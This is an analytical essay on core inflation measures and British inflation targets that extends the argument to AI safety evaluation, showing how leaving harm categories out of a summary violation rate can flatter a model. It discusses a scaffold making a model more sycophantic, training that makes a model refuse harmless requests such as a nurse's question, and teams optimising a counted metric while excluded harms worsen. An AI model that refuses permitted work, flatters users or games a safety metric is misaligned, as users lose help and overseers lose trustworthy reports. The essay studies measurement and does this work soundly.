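Nobody can observe the trend directly, even afterwards, so economists often judge these measures by how well they predict headline inflation. Almuzara and Sbordone, at the New York Fed, compared each measure with average headline inflation over the following 6, 12 and 24 months, from 1978 to 2023. They included the Multivariate Core Trend, a statistical model that their bank publishes. It splits each category's price changes into a lasting part and a passing part, based on how that category has behaved, then adds up the lasting parts using ordinary spending weights. The model includes gasoline, but counts a jump in its price only to the extent that past jumps have tended to last.

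The table shows the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the root mean square error, which gives large misses more weight. Most of the measures come in several versions, covering price changes over one, six or twelve months, and the table uses whichever version did best. The high-inflation years are 1978–1983 and 2020–2023.

| Measure | Next 12 months, all years | Next 24 months, all years | Next 24 months, 1984–2007 | Next 24 months, high-inflation years |
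|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core (no food or energy) | 1.36 | 1.39 | 0.81 | 2.73 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.34 | 1.28 | 0.70 | 2.44 |
| Median | 1.49 | 1.41 | 0.91 | 2.42 |
| Multivariate Core Trend | 1.35 | 1.35 | 0.75 | 2.69 |

The trimmed mean is usually slightly more accurate at the longer horizon. At six months, core is slightly more accurate than the others, with an error of 1.44 against 1.48 for the trimmed mean. The error depends much more on the period than on the measure. All four measures were off by well over two points in the high-inflation years, when a central bank would most have needed an accurate one.

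Almuzara and Sbordone conclude that weighting the data by how much signal it carries usually works best. Their results support this a little less strongly, since the New York model never beats the best version of every rival. But picking the best version takes hindsight, and the model performs nearly as well without it. With the model, economists can also give a noisy category less influence without discarding it.

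Other comparisons are just as inconclusive. In an earlier study, Verbrugge and Daniel Carroll found that the median predicted inflation better at longer horizons before mid-2007, and that core predicted it better at all horizons afterwards. In Verbrugge's 2022 paper, core tracked a five-year average of inflation slightly better, with an error of 0.39 points, compared with 0.40 for the trimmed mean and 0.42 for the median. He prefers the trimmed mean and the median for other reasons, including smaller revisions and less volatility.

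### Putting food back

If the 1970s list of exclusions is out of date, food is the obvious item to remove from it. Scott and colleagues, at the Kansas City Fed, compared the price of food eaten at home with that of other nondurable goods that core inflation includes, such as cleaning products and games. Between 1970 and 1989, food inflation typically varied by about 4 percentage points around its average, compared with 3 for the other goods. Between 1990 and 2019, both varied by about 2 points. Energy inflation varied by 11 points in both periods.

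One explanation for the change makes it easier to believe that it will last. Only about 15 cents of each dollar that Americans spend on food now goes to farms and agribusiness. Almost 30 cents goes to packing and processing and over 40 to transport, wholesalers and shops, whose costs depend on wages and rents, like those of other businesses. A drought therefore affects the grocery bill less than it used to. Eggs are still an exception because they need little processing.

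Then they tested whether putting food back would make forecasts worse. They forecast headline inflation three, six and twelve months ahead, first with core inflation and then with core plus food at home. The two sets of forecasts were nearly identical at every horizon. Excluding food thus doesn't seem to improve forecasts, and it loses the Fed some goodwill among grocery shoppers.

In a 2026 article, Martin proposes removing only energy goods, which are mainly gasoline and other fuels. Since 2001, the variance of their 12-month price changes has been 209 times that of headline inflation, compared with 18 times for electricity and gas supplied to homes and 3 times for food. Core inflation includes durable goods, whose variance is about the same as food's, and transportation and financial services, whose variances are higher. An index without energy goods has 61% of the variance of headline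 inflation, compared with 51% for core, but it leaves out only 2.8% of spending instead of 12.4%.

That is a good trade if the aim is to lose as little as possible. Martin's case against the trimmed mean is weaker. He criticizes it because its correlation with headline inflation is only 0.74, compared with 0.92 for his own index. But this correlation doesn't show which measure best tracks the trend, because headline inflation itself would score highest. A forecasting test would be more convincing, but the article doesn't include one for the new index. His point about timing is fair. The trimmed mean turned late in both the Great Recession and the pandemic, and in the year to May 2026 it was drifting down while headline and core inflation were both rising.

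The Fed may change which inflation figure it watches. At his first press conference after a policy meeting, its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, announced several task forces, including one on data and another on inflation frameworks.

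## Why did the Bank of England's target leave out mortgage interest?

US statisticians dropped food and energy because their prices are volatile. The British government left mortgage interest out of its inflation target in 1992 because raising interest rates, the usual way to bring inflation down, pushes mortgage interest up.

The Bank of England's *Inflation Report* (1993) explains that the Retail Prices Index (RPI) first covered the cost of owning a home in 1965, when statisticians estimated what each house would rent for, as the US does now. But Britain controlled private rents at the time, which made them a poor guide, and in 1975 the statisticians switched to mortgage interest.

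### How a rate rise raises inflation

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which compiles the index, models how much mortgage interest households pay. In an ONS worked example, the average household with a mortgage owes £40,000. The average across all households, including tenants and people who own their homes outright, is £15,978. At a mortgage rate of 5%, interest on that average debt is £799 a year.

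Suppose the Bank of England raises interest rates by one percentage point to slow inflation, and lenders pass the rise on. The average payment at 6% is £959, a fifth more than at 5%. If the average household spends £20,000 a year on everything in the index (an invented figure), mortgage interest has a weight of 4%. The rate rise therefore adds 0.8 points to RPI inflation, even if shop prices stay the same.

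A central bank that followed the RPI mechanically would end up reacting to its own rate rises. Suppose it raises rates by 1.5 points for every point of inflation above its target. If inflation is one point too high, the 1.5-point rise adds 1.2 points to the RPI. The bank then seems to need a further rise of 1.8 points, which would add another 1.4, and each round is bigger than the last. Lenders can put up mortgage rates almost at once, long before higher rates slow other prices.

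No central bank reacts quite that mechanically. The Bank looked at where inflation was heading over the next year or two, and the mortgage effect doesn't last that long. Helen Liddell, a Treasury minister, told Parliament in July 1998 that the boost from higher rates "unwinds after a year" (Hansard, 1998). Inflation is measured against prices 12 months earlier, so once rates stop rising, the jump in payments drops out of the comparison, although borrowers go on paying the higher amount.

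The Bank could have disregarded the effect, but persuading everyone else to do so was harder. In October 1990 the Labour MP Robert Sheldon told John Major, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), that high interest rates were raising the RPI, and that appeals for wage restraint wouldn't work while the index was rising. Major replied that Sheldon had given a stronger reason to change the price index than to change the policy, according to the John Major Archive's *Mr Major's Parliamentary Answer on Inflation* (1990). Both men had a point. Workers whose mortgage payments had gone up had good reason to ask for more pay, whatever had caused the increase.

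### Who chose the target

In September 1992 Britain left the Exchange Rate Mechanism, which had tied the pound to other European currencies, and the government needed a new basis for monetary policy. The next month the Chancellor, Norman Lamont, set a target range for RPIX inflation, which is based on the RPI without mortgage interest payments. The Independent's *Edited highlights from the Chancellor's letter* (1992) gives the target as 1% to 4% for the rest of that Parliament, falling to the lower part of the range by the end of the Parliament, and 2% or less in the long term.

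| Date | Target | Who set interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| October 1992 | RPIX, 1% to 4% | Chancellor |
| June 1995 | RPIX, 2½% or less | Chancellor |
| May 1997 | RPIX, 2½% | Bank of England |
| December 2003 | CPI, 2% | Bank of England |

The Bank never chose its own target. Until 1997 the Chancellor set both the target and interest rates, while the Bank gave advice and published a report on the government's progress. In May 1997 a new Chancellor, Gordon Brown, gave the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee control of interest rates but kept the choice of target. Under the Bank of England Act 1998, as a minister explained in Hansard (1998), the Treasury has to specify what price stability means at least once a year. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Governor of the Bank has to write the Chancellor an open letter explaining why.

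Choosing RPIX in 1992 made the government's record look worse than RPI would have, because interest rates had been falling and only RPI counted the resulting drop in mortgage payments. In December that year RPI inflation was 2.6%, well inside the target range, while RPIX inflation was 3.7%, close to the 4% ceiling. The level of the ceiling was more favourable to the government. The Independent noted that RPIX inflation had "conveniently" fallen to exactly 4% in September.

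The target also made it harder for a Chancellor to switch to whichever inflation figure looked better, because he had publicly committed to one. In June 1991, according to Hansard, Lamont told Parliament that headline inflation had fallen 5 points from its peak, but only 2.9 points without mortgage interest. Hansard (1992) records an MP complaining a year later that Lamont had previously favoured the figure without mortgage interest.

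The Bank considered leaving out food and energy too, as the US and Canada did. In its 1993 report, it accepted the case for excluding mortgage interest "on a consistent basis" but thought the argument for dropping other items was weaker. It warned that excluding items simply because their prices had changed relative to others could bias the figure. It also compared RPIX from 1978 to 1992 with a version that also left out food and energy, and found few periods when the difference mattered much.

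### When RPI and RPIX parted

The figures below, from ONS (2009), are 12-month percentage changes. By then the target was the Consumer Prices Index (CPI), which also leaves out mortgage interest. RPIY is RPIX without indirect taxes.

| Month | RPI | RPIX | RPIY | CPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| August 2007 | 4.1 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| November 2008 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
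| December 2008 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| June 2009 | −1.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Between July 2006 and July 2007, the Bank raised its interest rate from 4.5% to 5.75%. From October 2006 to August 2007, RPI inflation rose by 0.4 percentage points, while RPIX inflation, which excludes mortgage interest, fell by 0.5. Someone who followed only the RPI would have thought inflation was getting worse and the Bank needed to do more.

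By June 2009, during the financial crisis, the Bank had cut its rate to 0.5%, from 5% a year earlier, as The Independent reported, and RPI inflation was the lowest since records began in 1948. Falling prices usually call for lower interest rates, but the RPI was falling largely because the Bank had already cut them, and RPIX was still rising by 1%.

However, the gap between RPI and RPIX reflects house prices as well as what the Bank did. The ONS's model includes house prices over the previous 23 years, since people who buy at higher prices borrow more. When house prices have been rising for years, mortgage interest tends to rise even if the Bank leaves rates alone, and RPIX excludes that rise too.

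The full RPI didn't describe most people's costs well either. In the ONS's worked example, only about 40% of households have a mortgage. In 2009 many borrowers were paying much less interest, while tenants and outright owners saved nothing, so the 1.6% fall in the RPI was a poor measure of how either group's costs had changed.

### Taking out taxes as well

The Bank invented RPIY. *The Construction of RPIY* (Beaton and Fisher, 1995) describes how the Bank started from RPIX and removed local authority taxes, value added tax (VAT, a sales tax) and duties on goods such as alcohol, tobacco and fuel. The Bank took the tax out of each price and then out of each item's weight, scaled the weights back up, and combined everything again.

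Cigarettes show how much difference this makes. A typical packet cost £2.16 in January 1993 and £2.40 a year later, an increase of 11%. But £1.97 of the £2.40 was duty and VAT, which left 43p for everyone who made and sold the cigarettes, the same as the year before. The price of cigarettes in RPIY therefore hardly changed.

Beaton and Fisher say the technical reason for removing taxes is similar to the one for removing mortgage interest. A tax rise pushes prices up once but keeps the 12-month inflation rate higher for about a year, which they call "noise". A tax cut had the opposite effect in December 2008. When the government lowered VAT from 17.5% to 15%, RPIX inflation fell from 3.9% to 2.8% in a month, while RPIY inflation stayed at 3.9%. Shoppers were paying less, but the cut gave no reason to expect inflation to keep falling.

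The two exclusions differ in who controls the excluded item. Chancellors set VAT, while the Bank has set interest rates since 1997. Removing taxes therefore stops a Chancellor's decisions from distorting assessments of the Bank's performance, whereas removing mortgage interest stops the Bank's own decisions from distorting them.

RPIY also assumes nothing about how shops behave, a weakness that matters for any adjustment of this kind. If VAT goes up and shops absorb the increase for a month or two, RPIY falls, then rises again when they put up their prices. Beaton and Fisher warn that this can make RPIY more volatile than RPIX around a Budget. The government kept RPIX as its target.

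### The housing costs that stayed in

RPIX left out mortgage interest but kept rents and seven other housing costs. The Treasury listed the seven in *The New Inflation Target*, a note on the Bank of England's website: housing depreciation, council tax (a local property tax), buildings insurance, ground rent, and the fees of estate agents, surveyors and conveyancers. Together they made up 9.5% of RPIX. Depreciation represents the cost of keeping a house in good condition, but statisticians track it with house prices, so a housing boom still raised RPIX.

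The CPI left out all seven. It was the British version of the European index described earlier, which has no owner-occupied housing. When Brown made the CPI the target in December 2003, he lowered the target rate from 2½% to 2%, because the CPI also uses a different formula for averaging prices that tends to give a lower result. The actual gap was much wider than that half point. In October 2003 CPI inflation was 1.3 points below RPIX inflation, partly because of rising house prices, though the Treasury expected the gap to narrow to half a point within two years.

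But *Two Current Monetary Policy Issues*, a Bank of England speech from September 2003, put the likely long-run gap at about 0.8 points. If that was right, a 2% CPI target was slightly looser than the old one.

The change is a good example of a series break, a change of test or definition after which old and new results aren't comparable. CPI inflation was 1.3% in December 2003, according to the Bank of England's *Inflation Report*, well below the new target. If the October gap still held, RPIX inflation was about 2.6%, almost exactly at the old target. Some analysts quoted in The Independent's *New inflation target could halt interest rate increases* expected the switch to hold back further rate rises. According to the speech, the switch would make no difference in the long run, since the Bank would take the change of index into account.

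In 1993 the Bank also published an index that, instead of dropping mortgage interest, replaced it with a broader estimate of what it costs to live in a home you own. This included the return owners could have earned on the money tied up in the house, minus any gain in its value. Inflation on this index began rising steadily in early 1986, two years before the RPI gave a clear signal, and peaked more than a year before RPI inflation did. The calculation relies on some debatable assumptions about borrowing costs and investment returns, but the Bank found that reasonable alternatives didn't change either result.

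### What households lost sight of

Critics mostly accept that these exclusions help in setting interest rates, but object to using the same figure to describe the cost of living. The Royal Statistical Society's *Measuring inflation as households see it* (2023) argues for a separate household index that includes interest payments, alongside the indices designed for managing the economy. In 2013 the ONS introduced CPIH, a version of the CPI with owner-occupiers' housing costs estimated from rents. The Society's *A Consumer Price Index Designed Specifically to Measure Inflation* (2022) objects that rents often move differently from house prices and mortgages.

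The difference can be large. The Bank raised its rate from 0.1% in late 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023, and a borrower who had to replace a 2% mortgage with a 6% one would have paid three times as much interest. Owner-occupiers' housing costs in CPIH rose 4.8% in the year to that August (ONS, 2023).

In 1998, Australian statisticians removed mortgage interest from the main consumer price index itself, at the central bank's request. The Centre for Future Work's *The RBA's view of inflation reflects conventional economic wisdom* calls the reason logical but blames the change for a growing gap between how experts see the economy and how ordinary people experience it.

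Britain went on publishing the full RPI, so anyone could see what RPIX left out. In 2003 the Treasury also kept the RPI for raising pensions and benefits, so the target and the payments used separate indices. But in 2011, according to the ONS, the government began raising state benefits in line with the CPI, an index that had been chosen for setting interest rates.

The law still requires the ONS to publish the RPI every month, though the ONS strongly discourages its use. ONS (2018) says the RPI's averaging formula adds about 0.7 percentage points to inflation compared with the one in CPIH, and that house prices and interest rates heavily influence the RPI. Derbyshire County Council's *Retail Price Index* puts RPI inflation at 3.1% and RPIX inflation at 3.0% in May 2026, so the choice between them hardly mattered that month. The statistics authority plans to bring CPIH's methods into the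 RPI in 2030, which would remove mortgage interest from the RPI too.

### Would the same argument work for an AI model?

The rest of this section reasons by analogy and does not report a finding about any developer. An AI developer can change its model's violation rate in at least two ways. It can rewrite its usage policy, the rules on what people may use the model for, which changes what counts as a violation. It can also train the model to refuse more requests.

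A stricter policy is the closest match to mortgage interest. Suppose a model suggests specific drug doses in response to 40 of 1,000 health prompts, and the developer bans this as too risky. Until the developer retrains the model, the violation rate for health advice is four percentage points higher, although the model's behavior has not changed. A developer that expected buyers to judge it by this rate would have a reason not to tighten its rules. It makes sense to remove the effect of the new rule when comparing the model with its earlier versions.

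Loosening the policy lowers the violation rate. If a model writes explicit fiction in response to 80 of 1,000 prompts and the developer decides to allow it, those 80 responses no longer count as violations, but users get the same stories as before. The new rule may well be better, because some of what the old one banned may have been harmless. But the lower rate doesn't show that the model has improved, and readers need to know that the rule changed.

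In both cases, the goal is to remove the effect of the rule change, which doesn't require dropping the category. The developer can score the same responses under the old policy and the new one. Price statisticians do something similar with CPI-CT, a version of the CPI that holds tax rates constant. Dropping sexual content would also hide any real change in the model, such as a new tendency to write explicit stories for children. RPIX has a milder form of this problem because it excludes the effect of house prices on mortgages along with the effect of interest rates.

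Training a model to refuse more is different because it changes what users receive. If the violation rate for fraud drops because the model now refuses to write scam emails, the developer has achieved what it wanted. Excluding that drop from the core figure would be like excluding the part of a fall in inflation that came from higher interest rates slowing spending, which nobody proposed.

The side effects are more tempting to leave out. Suppose the same training makes the model refuse 9% of harmless requests, up from 2%. A nurse who asks about overdose symptoms and gets a refusal is worse off, and the refusal rate won't fall back after a year unless the developer retrains the model. These refusals should count, even though the developer could argue, as with RPIX, for excluding a number that goes up whenever it makes the model safer. The spam score that Alibaba left out of its core figure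 may be a similar case, if the training made its models too quick to call harmless messages spam.

Higher mortgage payments made borrowers worse off, so RPIX also left out a real cost. The government could defend the omission because it wanted a figure for setting interest rates, and the RPI still showed what households paid. A safety figure is more likely to be needed for both purposes. A developer may use it to check whether a round of training worked, but a hospital choosing a model wants to know how it will affect staff and patients, including any harm that the developer's training caused.

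It also matters who decides what to leave out. Since 1997 the Treasury has chosen the British inflation target, the ONS has calculated the index, and the Bank has been responsible for meeting the target. An AI developer that writes the policy, trains the model and chooses which categories of harm count has all three roles, so outsiders have less reason to trust even a sensible exclusion. They could at least check whether the exclusion ever makes the developer look worse. Leaving out mortgage interest made the British government look worse in December 1992, when it added 1.1 points to the inflation rate the government had asked people to judge it by.

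## When does leaving a category out give the wrong answer?

Leaving out a category can also make a developer look better than it should, and simple arithmetic can show when this happens and by how much.

The formula that links headline and core inflation also applies to violation rates: H = (1 − w)C + wX, where H is the headline figure, C is the core figure, X is the average rate in the excluded categories, and w is their share of the total weight.

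If Δ stands for the change from one release of a model to the next, it follows that

ΔH − ΔC = w(ΔX − ΔC)

The right-hand side is the error from treating the change in the core figure as the change in overall safety. It doesn't depend on how bad the excluded categories are, so leaving out a category with a high violation rate doesn't distort the trend if that category improves at the same pace as the others.

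### A worked example

Suppose a tester weights ten harm categories equally but leaves out two because their results fluctuate. The developer then releases a new version of the model.

| | Old version | New version | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight counted categories (core) | 2.0% | 1.5% | −0.5 |
| Two excluded categories | 6.0% | 12.0% | +6.0 |
| All ten categories (headline) | 2.8% | 3.6% | +0.8 |

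The developer can truthfully report that the core violation rate fell by a quarter, even though the rate over all ten categories rose by more than a quarter. By the formula, the two changes differ by 0.2 × (6.0 + 0.5), or 1.3 points.

The eight core categories together have four times the weight of the two excluded ones, so a 2-point rise in the excluded rate cancels a half-point fall in the core rate. Any larger rise makes the headline figure worse, even if the excluded rate doesn't double.

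A headline figure can hide opposite changes in the models it averages. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models directly and inside "scaffolds", which are programs that organise how a model works through a task. On one set of questions about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the same scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Gringras also estimated the reliability of a composite of four safety benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate was 0.25, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.88, which is far too uncertain for deciding whether to release a model.

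Some exclusions are harmless. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) examines an eight-indicator United Nations index of technological achievement. Dropping telephones and electricity left 18 of the 23 top-ranked countries in the same position and moved the other five by one or two places. This makes sense because these two indicators matter mostly at earlier stages of development.

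Leaving out other indicators in the same index can change the ranking a great deal. When the handbook's team varied several choices at once, such as the weights and the averaging method, the choice of which indicator to drop contributed to about 44% of the variation in how far countries moved. This fell to 21% when the averaging method was fixed. The Netherlands fell in the ranking whenever the team left out income from foreign royalties and licences. According to the handbook, a composite can hide serious failings in some dimensions, and ignoring those that are hard to measure can lead to bad policy.

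### Could the rise be chance?

The tester in the example thought the two excluded categories were too noisy to count, so their 6-point rise might itself be noise. Suppose each category has 200 prompts, which makes 400 for the excluded pair. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard method for comparing two rates, which is to add their squared standard errors and take the square root:

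√(0.06 × 0.94 / 400 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 400) ≈ 0.020, or 2 points

A rise of 6 points is three standard errors, which chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred.

The fall in the core figure is much less certain. Over 1,600 prompts, its standard error is nearly half a point, about the same as the fall itself. The tester has therefore left out the change with strong evidence and reported one that could easily be due to chance. Even the rise in the headline figure is only about one and a half standard errors. With 1,000 prompts per category, as in the MLCommons benchmark, all three changes would be clear.

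The comparison is more precise if both versions of the model answer the same prompts, because a prompt that one version fails on will often make the other fail too. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the rise falls from 2.0 points to about 1.5.

Prompts that resemble one another have the opposite effect. Suppose the 400 prompts are really 40 scenarios, each reworded ten times. A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, multiplies the squared standard error by

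1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of prompts per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, with 1 meaning identical. With ten rewordings per scenario and a ρ of 0.3, the multiplier is 3.7 and the standard error almost doubles, to 3.9 points, so the 6-point rise is only about one and a half standard errors. A ρ of about 0.15 is enough to make the rise doubtful.

Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test but increased it by only 10% on another, so a tester has to check how much it matters for each test.

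Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual error bars are too narrow for categories with fewer than a few hundred prompts. If a category has 50 prompts and no violations, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, but the Wilson method, one of the methods they recommend, puts the upper limit on the true violation rate at about 7%. They add that a large total number of prompts doesn't help, because each part of a benchmark needs its own error bars.

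Grader error is harder to deal with, since more prompts don't reduce it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start from a formula that, for violations, looks like this:

measured rate = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true rate

If the grader catches a share q₁ = 90% of violating responses and correctly passes a share q₀ = 97% of harmless ones, measured violation rates of 6% and 12% correspond to true rates of about 3.4% and 10.3%. The true rate therefore triples when the measured rate doubles.

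But this assumes that the grader makes the same mistakes on both versions. Suppose the new version writes longer responses, and the grader wrongly flags a little over 9% of the harmless ones, up from 3%. The measured rate would rise from 6% to 12% even if the model were no more harmful than before. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise says that a tester can reuse a correction for grader error on another model only if the grader behaves the same way on both. To check this, people would have to label a sample of responses from each version, and they don't always agree on the labels.

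### How long can noise justify an exclusion?

If the excluded results really are noisy, leaving them out removes the noise but biases the core figure. That bias can grow with every release, while the noise would stay about the same size.

A tester who includes the noisy category when measuring how much the headline figure has changed over n releases has to compare two measurements of that category, each with a typical random error of s points. The two errors combine to s√2. Because the category has weight w, this adds an error of about ws√2 to the measured change in the headline figure.

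Leaving the category out amounts to assuming that it changed by as much as the core did, as Silver pointed out for prices. If it actually drifts away from the core by d points per release, that assumption is wrong by nd points after n releases, which puts the headline out by wnd. Leaving the category out therefore gives the smaller error only while

n × d < s × √2

A category's weight doesn't affect whether leaving it out helps or hurts, because a small weight reduces both the error from omitting the category and the noise from including it.

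If s is 4 points and d is 1 point, s√2 is about 5.7 points. Leaving the category out is still slightly better after five releases, when the bias is 5 points, but it is worse after the sixth, when the bias reaches 6 points.

Measuring a violation rate of 9% with about 50 prompts would give a noise of 4 points. The table shows the release at which leaving the category out becomes the worse choice, for different numbers of prompts and rates of drift.

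| Prompts in the excluded part | Noise (s) | Drift of 0.5 points | Drift of 1 point | Drift of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.0 | 12th | 6th | 3rd |
| 200 | 2.0 | 6th | 3rd | 2nd |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

With 1,000 prompts, noise is hardly ever a good reason to leave out a category that is drifting.

The rule assumes steady drift in one direction. The energy prices that Verbrugge studied drifted for over a decade, but a category that swings back and forth around the core, as egg prices do around other prices, never builds up much bias. The rule also assumes that errors in different releases are independent and similar in size. It leaves out noise in the core figure, which would slightly weaken the case for leaving out any category.

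The release at which the switch comes depends on how the tester measures error and uses the data. The example uses the root mean square as the "typical error" and compares only the first and last results. With the average absolute error, the switch comes at the fifth release. It also comes at the fifth if the tester fits a straight line through all the results.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows d in advance, and the only way to learn it is to keep measuring the category. A good track record may not last, either. Silver describes a study of 102 core inflation measures for Australia, which tested whether past values of each measure helped to predict headline inflation while past headline inflation did not help to predict the measure. Over 1987 to 2003, 89 of the measures passed, but none passed when the test covered only the years from 1993.

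Leaving categories out works best when people are choosing between models at one point in time. For example, AI developers often train small models on different sets of data to decide which set to use for a large model. To find the parts of a benchmark most useful for this, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, divided the spread of different models' scores by the fluctuation in one model's score near the end of its training. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, the 16 subjects with the highest ratios had a higher combined ratio than the full test. Using only those subjects, the small models' ranking predicted the large models' ranking 2.6% more accurately.

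A low ratio was sometimes a sign of bad questions. Of 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, half were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Dropping questions whose listed answers are wrong is a good idea even if their results are steady.

But Heineman and colleagues measure accuracy by comparing small and large models on the same questions. So small models' results on the 16 subjects seem to predict large models' results on those subjects better than small models' results on the full test predict large models' results on the full test. That doesn't make the 16 subjects a better guide to the full test. Subjects in a knowledge test are also more interchangeable than harms. A model that knows more physics probably knows more chemistry, but a model that refuses to help with fraud may still respond badly to someone who is suicidal.

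*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of openly released language models, describes one exclusion that is clearly justified and one that is more doubtful. Its developers removed a yes/no test called BoolQ because models usually switched between predicting the more common answer and the less common one, which made the scores a poor measure of ability. They also left CruxEval out of their coding average because it was too noisy, although they say it measures a "relevant and unique capability", predicting what goes into or comes out of a piece of code. Leaving it out is reasonable when the average is used to choose between training runs, but an average used to track coding ability over several generations of models would miss that capability.

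### Choosing what to drop after seeing the results

In the worked example, the tester chose the two categories before running the test. Suppose instead that the tester looks at all ten changes first and then drops the two categories that worsened most, on the grounds that they look noisy.

Suppose too that the model hasn't changed, that its true violation rate is 5% in every category, and that each test uses 200 fresh prompts per category. The measured change in each category then has a standard error of 2.2 points. Among the ten categories, the two largest rises will average about 1.5 and 1.0 standard errors, so the other eight changes will average about 0.3 standard errors below zero. The core figure, which covers those eight, will therefore fall by about 0.7 points on average, even though the model is no safer. If the tester had named the two excluded categories in advance, the average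 change would have been zero.

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) compared thirteen forecasting methods on thirteen datasets. A researcher who reported only four of the datasets, about as many as most studies use, could choose them to make any one of six methods look the best, or any one of ten look like a top-three method. The paper's definition of cherry-picking includes unrepresentative choices made at random, because these can mislead readers even when nobody intends it.

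*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), which describes a widely used collection of datasets, demonstrates that a worthless idea can be made to look very good by reporting it on twenty selected datasets, even though every reported result is true. According to the paper, an outsider can hardly ever tell whether someone picked a subset before or after computing the results. Some suspicion is reasonable, because *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018), a survey of computer security papers, found that the tests researchers often leave out tend to be ones whose absence makes the result look better.

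Even a rule chosen honestly can mislead if the results determine what it leaves out. Silver gives the example of British beef prices, which rose in 2001 because of foot-and-mouth disease. A trimmed mean would have discarded the sudden rise but kept the smaller adjustments over the following months.

The same could happen with a safety figure. Suppose a tester averages the changes in ten categories at each release but ignores any change of more than 5 points. The tester ignores a jump in privacy violations from 3% to 11%, then counts each fall as the developer brings the rate back down by 2 points at a time over the next four releases. Those falls add up to an improvement of 0.8 points in the figure, although the rate has only returned to where it started.

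Dropping categories is one of many choices that can change a result. Gringras listed 29 such choices in a single study. Detecting refusals by keyword instead of with a language model grader would have created, reversed or overstated four of the study's five exploratory findings. Researchers in other fields often guard against this by publishing their plan before they collect data, a practice Gringras calls "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

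A researcher who has published a plan can still drop a bad test. Gringras planned to measure sycophancy with a set of questions that turned out not to test a safety property. Gringras added a different benchmark in a published addendum and reported the original questions separately, as a comparison. Readers can see what changed and why. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme that records whether developers set criteria in advance for excluding tasks, has the same purpose.

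### When developers work towards the core figure

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure."

In the ten-category test, suppose the developer's safety team has time for one project before the next release. Reducing the rate in the eight counted categories from 2.0% to 1.5% would lower the headline figure by 0.4 percentage points, while reducing the rate in the two excluded categories from 6% to 3% would lower it by 0.6. If the company judges the team by the core figure, the team gets no credit for the second project and will probably choose the first. Users then get a less safe model than they could have had, even though nobody cheated.

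*Embedded Agency* (2019) summarises four mechanisms of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant described, all of which could affect a core figure. In the regressional form, the measure and the goal are only imperfectly correlated. A developer that trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best core figure should therefore expect its results in the excluded categories to be less impressive. In the extremal form, the relationship between the measure and the goal changes when a developer pushes the measure very far. For example, eliminating the last few fraud violations might require a model that also refuses ordinary questions about banking.

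The causal form may be the most relevant. In earlier versions of a model, the counted and excluded rates may have fallen together because the same general training improved both. If the developer then trains the model only on examples from the counted categories, there is no particular reason to expect the excluded rates to fall too. The adversarial form is deliberate gaming, such as reclassifying awkward scam messages as spam when spam doesn't count.

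The harm from optimizing a core figure too far depends on what the figure leaves out. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure too far is merely useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal takes extreme values. In a core figure, the excluded categories create that gap. On this reasoning, the most dangerous categories to leave out are those where harm is usually slight but occasionally enormous.

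Their proof treats the goal and the gap as independent, which is unrealistic for a model whose training affects every category at once. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, and found that the nature of the effect didn't change when extreme values were rare in both the goal and the gap. They also constructed a case with a more extreme gap in which over-optimisation still occurs. These mathematical results concern idealised cases, so we can't use them to estimate how much a particular model would be affected.

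Goodhart's law also undermines the rule about noise and drift. A developer that leaves privacy out of the figure it works towards may well neglect privacy, and then the exclusion itself increases d. Leaving eggs out of core inflation doesn't make farmers neglect their hens in the same way. Past results won't show this effect if they come from a time when the category still counted. Silver describes a related problem with prices, which is that core inflation may look like a poor predictor only because the central bank responds to it.

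The fall in Alibaba's spam scores could be an example, but nothing published shows that the team neglected spam because it didn't count.

The Olmo 3 developers kept four benchmarks out of the set they used to make decisions, to guard against tuning their models to their own tests. They ran those four separately to see whether the improvements carried over.

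## What do AI developers leave out of their summary safety findings?

Large AI developers seldom average their safety results into one number, so their reports have no core figure in the strict sense. A developer usually publishes a table or a long series of test results and sums them up in a sentence or two, saying for instance that the new model is about as safe as the old one. A harm can be missing from that summary because the developer never tested for it, or tested for it and left out the result. The developer may also publish a worse result and explain why it doesn't matter much, replace the test so that old and new results can't be compared, or stop tracking the risk.

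Few of these cases amount to a hidden decline. The clearest are three Google model cards whose written findings leave out a rise in violations shown in the table. In most other cases, readers can't tell whether anything got worse, which is a problem but not evidence of a decline.

### Harms that nobody tested

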